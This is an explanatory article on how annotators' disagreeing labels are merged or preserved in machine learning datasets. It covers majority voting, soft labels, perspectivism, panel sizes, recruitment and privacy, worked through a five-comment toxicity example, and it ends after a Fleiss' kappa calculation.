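# One label or many: combining annotators' labels and modelling their disagreement in supervised learning datasets

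## How several people's answers become one label

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples that people have already answered. To build a filter for toxic comments, a team might collect thousands of comments, ask people to mark each one as toxic or not, and train a model on the result. Each comment is an item, the mark is its label, and the person who assigns it is an annotator. Often several annotators label the same item, and often they disagree. Teams usually merge the answers into one label, which they treat as correct from then on. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether an outvoted answer is a mistake that should be left out of the dataset or a reasonable judgement that the model should learn from too.

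The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. It takes in a comment and outputs a probability that the comment is toxic. During training, a program compares this probability with the stored label, computes a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times. To test the finished model, the team takes labelled items that it held back from training and counts how often the model's answer equals the label. In their ordinary form, training and testing both need exactly one target per item. The team can easily check whether the model's answer equals "toxic", but there is no clear way to tell whether it equals "two people out of five said toxic".

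Annotators misread sentences and hit wrong keys, and collecting labels from several people protects against such mistakes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) gives reliability as the usual reason for collecting more than one label per item. Suppose that every item has a right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority of three annotators is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90, and the majority of five with probability 0.94. The gain is smaller if annotators tend to make the same mistake, and the calculation does not apply to items that have no right answer.

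Extra opinions cost money, though. A budget of 10,000 answers can cover 10,000 comments with one label each or 2,000 comments with five. Many teams have preferred the larger dataset. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, described it as standard practice to show the vast majority of examples, often more than 90 percent, to only one annotator each, and to give a small share to more than one annotator to measure agreement. The examples with one label have nothing to merge, and nobody can tell which of them other people would have labelled differently.

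When an item has several answers, dataset builders tend to keep only one, out of habit and convenience. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call voting the fastest, cheapest and most common way to remove disagreement. They note that most standard training methods cannot take several answers per item, and that a model is harder to check without a single correct answer. Quality control is another reason to keep one answer, because a team that believes each item has one correct answer will see the outvoted answers as noise and removing them as cleaning.

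Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 on how people label data. In *The Consensus Trap*, they define "ground truth", the common name for the merged labels, as the labels that practitioners *assume* to be correct. They argue that the convention of a single truth is more than a technical matter, because it is a decision to organise the work in a way that puts efficient data collection ahead of the variety of human judgement. Their view is compatible with the practical reasons above, since a team that votes to save money is still deciding whose answers to drop.

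### Five comments and five annotators

Suppose that five annotators, A to E, each judge the same five comments and write 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic.

| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote | Share answering 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
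| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Answers that match the vote | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 of 25 | |

Majority vote stores the answer that most of an item's annotators gave. Here it yields 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, which matches 20 of the 25 answers. The five mismatches are spread unevenly, with none from A or B, one from C, and two each from D and E.

The five outvoted answers also differ in kind, but the vote treats them all the same way. D and E agree with each other on every comment, including comments 2 and 3, where they depart from the majority. On comment 5, only C is outvoted. D and E may share a stricter idea of what is toxic, and C may have made a mistake, but five comments are far too few to establish either, and C may have had a good reason.

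It also gives comments 2, 3 and 4 the same label, 0, although nobody objected to comment 4 and two of the five annotators objected to each of the others. The labels for comments 2 and 3 depend on which annotators took part. If the team had hired only three of the five, chosen at random, comment 2 would have been labelled toxic in three of the ten possible trios, the ones that include both D and E.

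Some teams use stricter versions of the rule. Klie and colleagues describe versions that allow at most one annotator to dissent, or none. Allowing one dissenter would keep comments 1, 4 and 5 and leave 2 and 3 without a label, while requiring unanimity would keep only 1 and 4. When an item has no majority, teams either discard it or ask one more annotator. Ties cannot occur when an odd number of annotators choose between two answers, but they can when there are more than two. The most frequent answer may then also fall short of half the votes. For example, if five people choose "insult", "insult", "joke", "threat" and "neither", the usual rule stores "insult" even though only two people chose it.

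### What a dataset can store

A team can store these 25 answers in three forms. The *single label* is the one answer left for each item after merging, also called the "gold label" or "ground truth". The *soft label* is the share of annotators who chose each answer, so comment 2 gets 0.4 for toxic and 0.6 for not toxic. *Annotator-level labels* are the unmerged answers, each stored with an identifier for the annotator who gave it, such as "comment 2, annotator D, 1". The identifier can be an arbitrary number, as long as each annotator keeps the same one across items. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey by Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), calls these individual labels "disaggregated".

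Counting the annotator-level labels gives the soft labels, and picking the largest share in the soft labels gives the majority vote. Neither step can be reversed, and the table is small enough to count how much information each one loses. Each comment has 32 possible patterns of five answers, and 16 of them produce any given majority. The majority labels 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 are therefore consistent with 16⁵ tables, a little over a million. The soft labels are consistent with 500, because there are ten ways to choose the two people who called comment 2 toxic, ten ways to do so for comment 3, and five ways to choose the lone dissenter on comment 5. The same two people call both comments 2 and 3 toxic in only 50 of those 500 tables. So the soft labels already lose the most striking fact about D and E, that they always agree.

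A soft label can also mislead if it is reported without the number of annotators. A share of 0.4 could mean two people out of five or eight out of twenty, and the larger group gives much stronger evidence of how a wider population would answer.

Some single labels, however, don't come from counting votes. If the five annotators discuss comment 2 and agree on "toxic", nobody can compute that label from their original answers. The same is true when an expert decides the disputed items. And if a team wants to give some annotators' votes more weight than others, it needs annotator identifiers to know which weight applies to each vote.

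Storing 25 short records instead of five is easy. The expense is in collecting the answers, and a team that merges them by voting has already paid for that. Klie and colleagues therefore suggest that teams publish the raw answers alongside the merged dataset, so that later users can merge them differently or not at all.

### From observer error to human label variation

Statistical methods for handling conflicting answers are older than the datasets that now depend on them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from the problem of errors in patient records. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes the setting as coding what doctors say about patient histories. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true response.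 Their model still assumes that a true response exists and treats differences between observers as errors.

Crowdsourcing, which hands small tasks to many people over the internet, made conflicting answers common. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected 21,690 labels for five language tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work, for a total of $25.82. They gathered ten answers per item and compared the combined answers with experts' labels. On rating emotions in news headlines, the average of about four non-experts agreed with other experts as well as a single expert did, though for fear even ten non-experts were not enough.

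In another of their tasks, annotators read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority vote differed from the experts' label only once, by nine votes to one, on a sentence about the Egyptian president. The experts' label, "head of a company", was wrong. Merging can hardly work better than this, and it helped that the question had one right answer.

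Aroyo and Welty, who worked with sentences from medical texts, found questions that had no single right answer. One sentence reports that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a particular disease. When asked how the drug and the disease were related, some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Both answers look reasonable, and most experts could not tell the two relations apart in a sentence either. Aroyo and Welty drew on cases like this to list seven "myths" of annotation, including that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that one annotator per example is enough.

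They proposed treating disagreement as information about the sentence. For each sentence, they counted how many people had chosen each relation and kept all the counts. Dividing these counts by their total gives a soft label. In their experiments, the relative shares stabilised at around 15 people per sentence, far more than most projects pay for, though they warned that this number probably varies with the subject. Disagreement could also mean that someone was doing the job badly, and they used the same counts to look for such people.

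The term "human label variation", which has since caught on, comes from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). It refers to disagreement that arises because more than one answer is plausible, not because someone made a mistake. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. In Plank's view, a majority vote makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but often not for a question like whether a comment is toxic. Plank sorted existing methods into those that resolve variation, by merging answers or discarding contested items, and those that embrace it. Plank also urged teams to release each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of their data.

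Cabitza and colleagues developed the same concern into a programme called perspectivism, the view that datasets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgements. They distinguish a weak form, in which a team gathers many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong form, in which it keeps all the answers through training or testing. A team that collects five answers and takes a vote already meets the weak definition, so only the strong form challenges ordinary practice. A companion initiative, the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, calls on researchers to distribute datasets with the answers unmerged. Frenda and colleagues trace how a community grew around these ideas, with shared tasks on learning from disagreement in 2021 and 2023 and a first workshop in 2022.

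Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus* and find that research has since shifted from estimating one hidden truth towards predicting individual annotators' answers or the whole spread of answers. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) goes further and credits human label variation with a paradigm shift in natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle human language.

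Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, taken from a catalogue as of late 2022. In about 200 of them, annotators' answers could have needed merging. Of these, 34 percent reported a majority vote, 14 percent had someone settle the labels by hand, and 1 percent used a statistical model of the kind Dawid and Skene introduced. Another 46 percent did not say what they had done. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Their categories for resolving disagreements include soft labels, voting, discussion and expert rulings. But papers still often leave out how they resolved disagreements, so a reader may be unable to tell whether five people agreed on a label or three outvoted two.

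## Deciding what the labels are for, and collecting them

When D and E call comment 2 toxic and the other three annotators do not, whether anyone is wrong depends on what the team asked them. If all five had a written definition of toxicity, then either someone misapplied it or it doesn't cover the comment. If the team asked for personal opinions, all five may have answered correctly. A team therefore has to decide what the labels are for before it collects any, because merging the answers in a new way later won't change the question people answered.

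### A rule to apply or a judgement to report

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named two approaches to annotation. In *prescriptive annotation*, annotators apply a written rule regardless of their own opinion, while in *descriptive annotation* they give their own judgement. The terms are used as in linguistics, where a descriptive grammar records how people speak and a prescriptive one sets rules for how they should speak.

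Prescriptive annotation gives a team control over what its model learns. It also makes disagreement useful for finding mistakes. Either an annotator has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the team can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Outsiders can read the rule and object to it. Most of the work comes early. Someone who knows the subject has to write the guidelines, try them out and revise them, and annotators need training and time to look things up. The guidelines Facebook's moderators used in 2021, which a whistleblower made public, were 300 pages long. No set of guidelines covers everything, so annotators still rely on their own opinions for some items. The team must also choose whose idea of toxicity becomes the rule, and it may choose badly if the people most affected have no part in the decision.

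Descriptive annotation needs much less instruction but many more annotators. It works like a survey, so the team has to specify which population it wants to describe and recruit enough of its members. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture needs dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds. They cite a toxicity study that recruited 641 annotators and could give them only 15 items. Disagreement also stops being a reliable sign of error. Two people may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them misread the comment, and the team can't tell which from the labels alone. Frenda and colleagues classify perspectivist annotation as descriptive.

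Many dataset builders ask annotators something like "Is this comment toxic?" without giving them a full rule or asking for their personal opinion. One annotator then guesses what a platform's policy would be, while another gives their own opinion. A company that trains a moderation model on these labels gets an inconsistent policy, and a researcher studying opinions can't separate them from guesses about what the builders wanted. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground with no clear use.

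To show how much the instructions matter, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group made the same judgement as the second group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

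| Group | Average agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The raw percentages look less dramatic because chance would produce most of the agreement in the first and third groups. With these figures, chance alone accounts for about 67 percent.

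The control group saw the same "criteria" wording as the group with full guidelines, yet its members agreed with one another no more than people who were openly giving their opinions. They also tended to disagree about the same posts. So the official wording of the question had very little effect, and a brief definition, which is about as much as many dataset builders supply, did not get annotators to apply rules instead of their own opinions.

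The experiment didn't test whether the guidelines were good. Twenty people can apply a bad rule consistently, and kappa could still have been 0.78 if the rule had wrongly exempted some kind of abuse. The experiment also covered only one set of guidelines and 200 posts from a single collection, so the increase in agreement may be different for other tasks. A rule about sarcasm, for instance, might be much harder to write.

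Annotators also label differently depending on how they think their labels will be used. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged pictures of outfits. Some said whether an outfit fitted a description, and others whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it fitted the description. A team that collects factual labels and then uses them to enforce a rule will therefore enforce it more harshly than its annotators would have. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers that the paper also cites, more than two thirds thought that knowing the purpose of a task would help them with confusing items.

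### Three tasks

Suppose first that a platform wants to enforce its written policy on abuse. It needs prescriptive labels, because users can reasonably expect the same post to get the same treatment whoever reviews it. If D and E keep flagging comments that the policy allows, the platform should retrain them or reconsider the policy. A soft label of 0.4 has no obvious meaning here, except as a sign that the policy is unclear.

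A researcher who wants to know what people find offensive needs a descriptive dataset, because telling annotators what counts as offensive would replace their own views with the researcher's. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, while people everywhere judged support for mass murder or human trafficking to be very harmful. A descriptive dataset can show that difference between topics, whereas in a prescriptive one, whoever wrote the guidelines would already have decided how to label each topic.

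Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, applies the choice to hate against sexual minorities. A team building a moderation system should start from local law and write precise rules with worked examples of borderline cases, while a team studying opinion should keep its definition loose and ask whether the annotator considers the text hateful. Bhandari warns against moving labels from one use to the other, because personal judgements will include implicit hate and so can't be used to train a model meant to catch only explicit attacks.

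The third task, reading a scan for signs of cancer, fits neither description well. Whether the patient has cancer doesn't depend on what any radiologist thinks, and a radiologist's label is a prediction that a biopsy can later check. Written criteria can help radiologists read scans alike, but a consistent or sincere reading may still be wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues report a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images. They take this as evidence that the majority label represented the experts poorly. That would be a serious defect in a survey of opinion, but for the scan it matters more whether the majority was right, which agreement among the 13 can't establish. *Position* (2026) argues that experts don't work like oracles or sensors, because medical experts differ from one another and from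 their own earlier readings. It also makes the broader claim that every ground truth is a human construction, because other choices in producing it would have led to different labels. This is true of a panel's vote but less persuasive for the biopsy, because voting can't change the tissue, even though people choose whom to test and how to classify the result.

Where biopsy results exist, the team should use them as the labels and treat the radiologists' answers as evidence about how hard each scan is to read. Most scans will have no biopsy result, because doctors don't biopsy patients who look healthy. For those scans, it makes sense to keep each radiologist's answer and stated confidence. The team can then use the scans that have biopsy results to work out whose readings deserve more weight.

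### Sincerity, truth and working conditions

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects to the descriptive approach as perspectivists practise it, partly because of annotators' working conditions. Crowdsourced annotation is repetitive and poorly paid, it can expose people to a lot of hateful material, and annotators may know nothing about the project they are working on. The Perspectivist Data Manifesto condemns merging labels because it destroys annotators' opinions, but Valette finds no criticism there of the job itself, and only a footnote about pay. Keeping every annotator's label does not improve these conditions. Valette adds that arduous conditions can cause variation, so some of what perspectivists value as a difference in outlook may be the result of tiredness.

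The other complaint, from Valette, is that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity. Five sincere answers about comment 2 show how five people reacted, but they don't establish anything about the comment. If reactions are what matters, Valette argues, a team ought to know whether each annotator was hungry, unhappy or worried at the time, and it will need psychologists and sociologists to do the job properly.

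Röttger and colleagues' distinction already resolves much of the complaint about truth. A survey of what people find offensive is meant to record facts about people, so it needs sincere answers, but the five answers need not all be true of the comment. The complaint does hold against a team that collects opinions and then presents them as the truth about a text. It also holds for the scan, because whether a tumour is benign doesn't depend on how many people sincerely read it that way. A team can measure part of the effect of passing moods by showing annotators the same item twice.

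Keeping the labels does not improve working conditions, and perspectivists have less to say in reply to this criticism. Fleisig and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to perspectivism, concede something close to Valette's point. They note that researchers are under pressure to collect data fast, which makes it harder to give annotators a say in the project. They add that a team that seeks out members of minority groups for their opinions may burden them without giving them a better product.

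Valette would rather reduce annotation than improve it. One suggestion is to judge larger units, for example by collecting all the tweets of an author known for hatred instead of asking people to mark hateful tweets one by one. Another is to use texts that already have labels, such as reviews with star ratings. Both would spare annotators some unpleasant work, but neither replaces labelling in general. Authors known for hatred also post harmless tweets, so labels for authors would be wrong for many single tweets, and somebody must still decide which authors count as hateful. Star ratings exist for films and restaurants, but not for most classification tasks.

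### How many annotators an item needs

Suppose that 40 percent of a population would call comment 2 toxic, the same share as among the five annotators. A team that draws five people at random gets a "toxic" majority whenever three or more of them belong to that 40 percent. The probability is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

So for almost a third of such panels, the dataset would store the label that most of the population rejects. The observed share is also unreliable. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the panel's share and the population's, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), where n is the number of annotators.

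| Annotators | Chance of a "toxic" majority | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.22 |
| 15 | 21% | 0.13 |
| 25 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.05 |

Going from three annotators to five barely helps on an item like this, and halving the error always takes four times as many annotators. Items on which nearly everyone agrees need far fewer. If only 5 percent of the population would call a comment toxic, the majority vote of five annotators would be wrong about once in 860 times.

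The team sees only the vote and has to estimate the population's share from it. If every share between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 vote leaves a 34 percent chance that most of the population takes the other side. After a 4–1 vote the chance is 11 percent, and after a unanimous one it is below 2 percent. In the table of five comments, the stored labels for comments 2 and 3 would each have about a one-in-three chance of being the minority view.

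Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this kind of instability on real items with ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 annotators per item. Most of its items come from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took these items from older datasets, choosing ones where only three of five annotators had backed the stored label. When 100 people annotated them, the majority label differed from the stored one on a substantial minority of the items. Because the researchers chose items with close votes, the rate across a whole dataset would be lower.

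Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a question with two answers, so that a majority can be statistically significant. If 12 people answered by tossing coins, a split of 10–2 or wider would come up about 4 percent of the time, below the usual 5 percent threshold. Five coin-tossers would be unanimous about 6 percent of the time, so no vote among five people can be significant, even on comments 1 and 4. Requiring significance is strict for a team with good reason to expect agreement, but about right for a team that wants to report what a population thinks of a single comment.

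### More items or more annotators

Few teams can pay for 100 answers for every item, so they have to decide how to divide their budget. Studies of this have reached opposite conclusions. The three discussed here are all about test data, which teams use to find out which system is better.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, favoured many annotators per item. No existing dataset was large enough for a direct experiment, so they fitted a statistical simulator to real datasets and used it to generate as many answers as they needed. They also simulated two models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the humans, and model B from a slightly distorted one, so a good test should find A better. They then varied the number of items and the number of answers per item to see when a significance test detected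 the difference. For many common measures, five to ten answers per item were too few. On a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 answers per item could give more reliable results than collecting fewer answers on more items.

They treated all answers as independent, as if each came from a new person. But annotators label many items and carry their habits from one to the next. If the team had hired more lenient people instead of D and E, the shares for comments 2 and 3 would have changed together. So 25 answers from five people contain less information about a population than 25 answers from 25 people.

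Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how this affects the number of answers needed. They resampled real annotators from datasets with stable identifiers, which kept each person's habits intact. In one dataset, the same people labelled a whole batch of 20 social media comments. Telling the two models apart by accuracy took 500 answers when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept them. In DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that annotators checked for safety, 1,000 answers were enough either way for a measure that compares the shares of each answer, but the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100. At 100 annotators each, 1,000 answers cover only ten conversations, which can hardly represent what people discuss with a chatbot.

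Pandita and colleagues conclude that builders of test sets should seriously consider hiring more annotators per item, but their results are more mixed than that advice suggests. The best number of annotators per item ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the dataset and the measure, and it was 1 for accuracy on the social media comments.

By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single translator per item and as many items as the budget allows. The researchers wanted a ranking of machine translation systems that would stay the same if the evaluation were repeated. Professional translators marked each translation's errors as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 scores, with three translators on every document, and simulated smaller studies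 by drawing from them. They compared using one translator on each of a given number of documents with using two translators on each of half as many.

The studies differ mainly in what they are trying to estimate. Riley and colleagues wanted each system's average quality. If a team collects *K* answers on each of *N* items, the uncertainty in such an average has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between items) / *N* + (variance between annotators) / (*N* × *K*).

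The budget fixes the total number of answers, *N* × *K*, so the second part stays the same however the team divides the answers among items. The first part shrinks as *N* grows, so one answer per item is best. With 1,000 answers and both variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.045 with one answer per item and 0.105 with ten.

The calculation changes if the team wants to know how well a model predicts the share of people who would object to each comment. Suppose again that the true share for comment 2 is 0.4, and that one model predicts 0.4 and another predicts 0.5. Against the share in a random panel of five, the first model is off by 0.17 on average and the second by 0.20, so they look almost equally good. Against a panel of 100, the average errors are 0.04 and 0.10. Adding more items would eventually reveal the difference too, but each comparison would be noisy, so larger panels tend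 to work better for measures that use shares.

The formula also leaves out translators' consistent habits, such as harshness. If a harsh translator rates most of one system's output, that system will look worse than it is, however many items are rated. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend that the same translator judge every system's version of a given document, so that harshness affects all the systems alike, and that all translators do an equal share of the work. They found that pairs of translators agreed far better on the overall ranking of the systems than on the ranking for any one document, which also suggests that differences between documents were the larger problem. They caution that the balance may differ in other tasks.

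The balance is probably different for offensive comments, because annotators differ in opinion as well as in how harshly they rate. A team that needs both a reliable overall score and reliable shares of annotators choosing each label can assign one or two annotators to most items and several dozen to a random subset.

### Whom to recruit

A larger panel reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. Suppose 60 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older people would call comment 2 toxic, and the population is half young and half old. The true share is 40 percent. If four fifths of the people on a crowdsourcing platform are young, the share there is 52 percent, and hiring more annotators tends to bring the team's estimate closer to that figure instead of the true one. Fleisig and colleagues cite 2016 data showing that American workers on Mechanical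 Turk were disproportionately white and young. They also note that platforms often don't limit how much one person may label, so a few annotators can supply most of a dataset.

Writers disagree about whether recruitment matters for prescriptive labels. Bhandari thinks that a team can hire anyone if the rules are precise enough, and that only descriptive work calls for diversity or for people from the targeted group. Röttger and colleagues advise recruiting a diverse group in both cases, because personal bias persists even with explicit guidance. Their advice seems safer, since annotators can't apply a rule against bullying to bullying they don't notice. In a cyberbullying study that Bhandari describes, outsiders were less likely than the people who wrote the posts to pick up implicit references to bullying.

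Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe in unusual detail how to recruit annotators for descriptive labels. The items are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The smaller of the two collections has 350 conversations. For it, the researchers planned to recruit 120 annotators in the United States, ten in each of 12 groups formed from three age bands and four ethnic categories. They recruited 123, and each labelled all 350 conversations, which takes nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation.

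The final groups did not match the plan. After the annotation was finished, the researchers removed 19 annotators for poor-quality work. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age band and 27 in the oldest. Thirteen described themselves as multiracial, a category that was not in the original design. Equal groups are useful for comparing groups, but a team that wants to estimate the opinion of the whole country has to reweight them by their real sizes.

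In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34 percent of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the crowd had called it safe. The experts may have applied different standards or known things the crowd did not. The experts at Google who wrote the guidelines and the public who use the chatbot were in effect answering different questions, so this one dataset shows the difference between prescriptive and descriptive labels.

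### What to record

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes dividing disagreement into parts that come from the item, the annotator, the occasion and the pairing of annotator and item, so that a team can judge whether a consensus label is appropriate. A team can divide disagreement this way only if it planned for it when collecting the data.

Annotator identifiers are the first thing to collect, but they are of little use unless annotators label some of the same items. If D labels one set of comments and A another, and D marks more of them as toxic, D may be stricter or may have been given more toxic comments. DICES avoids this problem by having every annotator label every item, which is practical for 350 items but not for 100,000. It takes fewer labels to give all annotators a small common set and divide the rest among them. Each annotator also has to label enough items for a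 pattern to show. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists enough labels per annotator among its requirements for future datasets, together with information about the annotators and a range of perspectives measured against a stated population.

Giving annotators some items twice shows how consistent each of them is. *Consistency is Key* (2025) found that people contradicted their own earlier answers around 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers in the field rarely report this. Two annotators with the same outlook who contradicted themselves at that rate would also disagree with each other around 25 percent of the time, so only disagreement above that level is evidence that people see things differently. The repeats should be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first answers.

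Recording how long annotators spend on each item helps to find those who aren't reading. Aroyo and colleagues checked how often each annotator took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and which annotators gave every conversation the same label. Fast answers are fairly strong evidence of carelessness, but identical answers are weaker evidence because someone might sincerely find nothing unsafe in 350 conversations, and removing that person would remove an opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items so clear that no attentive person could disagree.

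Annotators should be able to say that the question doesn't fit. Cabitza and colleagues recommend allowing several labels for one item, a "none of these" option and a way to report that the available labels are inadequate. They also recommend recording annotators' confidence, pay and instructions, and which answers the team discarded. DICES had an "unsure" option, which annotators chose for about 6 percent of the overall ratings.

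Teams usually ask annotators about their age, gender and ethnicity, but researchers disagree about how much this information helps to predict annotators' answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend collecting other information as well. In one study of hate speech, annotators' use of social media and their opinion on whether toxic content online is a problem were very informative. In another case, apparent errors by Venezuelan image labellers arose because the Spanish translations of some English words covered slightly different objects. Asking the labellers about their native language might have revealed this.

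### Consent and the risk of recognition

Recording these details about annotators makes a dataset more useful, but it also makes the annotators easier to recognise. In DICES, everyone signed a consent form, could leave at any time, and answered the background questions after the labelling, with "prefer not to answer" as an option throughout. The published rows contain no names, but they carry an anonymous identifier and the person's gender, ethnic group and age band. Two genders, five ethnic categories and three age bands make 30 combinations, with about four of the 123 annotators in each on average and fewer in the rarer ones. Adding three levels of education would lower the average to 1.4. Someone who knew these facts about a colleague, and knew that the colleague took part, could then often pick out the right row.

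They would find a long series of judgements there, many of them on conversations about race, politics and gender. 350 answers under one identifier come close to a profile of a person's opinions, even though a single answer reveals little. The risk is greater if a team publishes a crowdsourcing platform's worker IDs, because anyone can then link a person's answers across datasets.

Consent can't fully solve this, because annotators agree before anyone knows what later users will combine the data with. The DICES consent form lets annotators ask for data linked to their personal information to be deleted, but it also allows Google to publish de-identified answers without limit. The licence then lets anyone repost those answers, so nobody can recall the copies. Fleisig and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between rich data and privacy, and mention methods that need less data or leave ownership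 with the community concerned.

With little effort, a team can give each annotator a new random number for every dataset, publish only broad categories, and tell annotators plainly that strangers will be able to read all their answers side by side. It can also release the answers openly but share the background data only with researchers who sign an agreement. Dropping the identifiers would protect annotators better, but it would reduce the dataset to soft labels.

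## Telling mistakes from differences of judgement

On comment 5, C was the only annotator to answer "not toxic". C may have hit the wrong key or may have taken the comment for a joke between friends. The stored answer is 0 either way, so a team needs more data to find out which happened. The data it should collect depends on the cause it suspects.

| Possible cause | What would reveal it | What to do |
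|---|---|---|
| A slip | The annotator answers differently when asked again | Correct the label |
| Spam, or answering without reading | Very fast answers, wrong answers to control items | Remove that person's answers and recruit someone else |
| An ambiguous item, or one with too little information | Many annotators are unsure, or explain their answers by different readings of the text | Add context, allow several labels or keep the spread of answers |
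| Unclear instructions | Annotators' explanations show that they were answering different questions | Rewrite the instructions and label the affected items again |
| Different values or experience | The same people repeat their answers and stand by their reasons | Keep the answers if the team wants opinions; otherwise clarify the rule and retrain |

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They list similar sources of disagreement: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. They stress that problems that look alike in the labels often need different remedies. If C made a slip, correcting C's answer would fix it. But if the instructions didn't specify whether jokes count, the correction would do little good, because the next joke would divide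 the annotators again.

Spam is the easiest cause to check for. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies and mixed in some pairs of identical replies, which anyone paying attention should notice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgements because they were incomplete, came with a failed attention check or otherwise looked abnormal.

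The other causes are harder to separate, partly because they combine. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much variation may come from individual annotators' reactions to particular items, more than from the annotators' characteristics or the items alone. So D may be strict only about whatever comments 2 and 3 have in common. Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic from random variation. Most of the tests below rely on that distinction, because a systematic difference should appear again when the team asks again, while a slip usually shouldn't.

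### Fleiss' kappa

Most teams start with an agreement coefficient such as Fleiss' kappa, which needs no extra data beyond the labels. Its formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over the items. Five annotators form ten pairs. On comments 1 and 4, all ten pairs agree. On comments 2 and 3, four pairs agree, namely D with E and the three pairs among A, B and C. On comment 5, the four people who answered "toxic" form six agreeing pairs. The average is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.68.

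The formula estimates chance agreement by pooling all 25 answers. Thirteen of them, or 52 percent, are "toxic", so two people answering at random at these rates would match with probability 0.52² + 0.48² ≈ 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36, meaning the annotators achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

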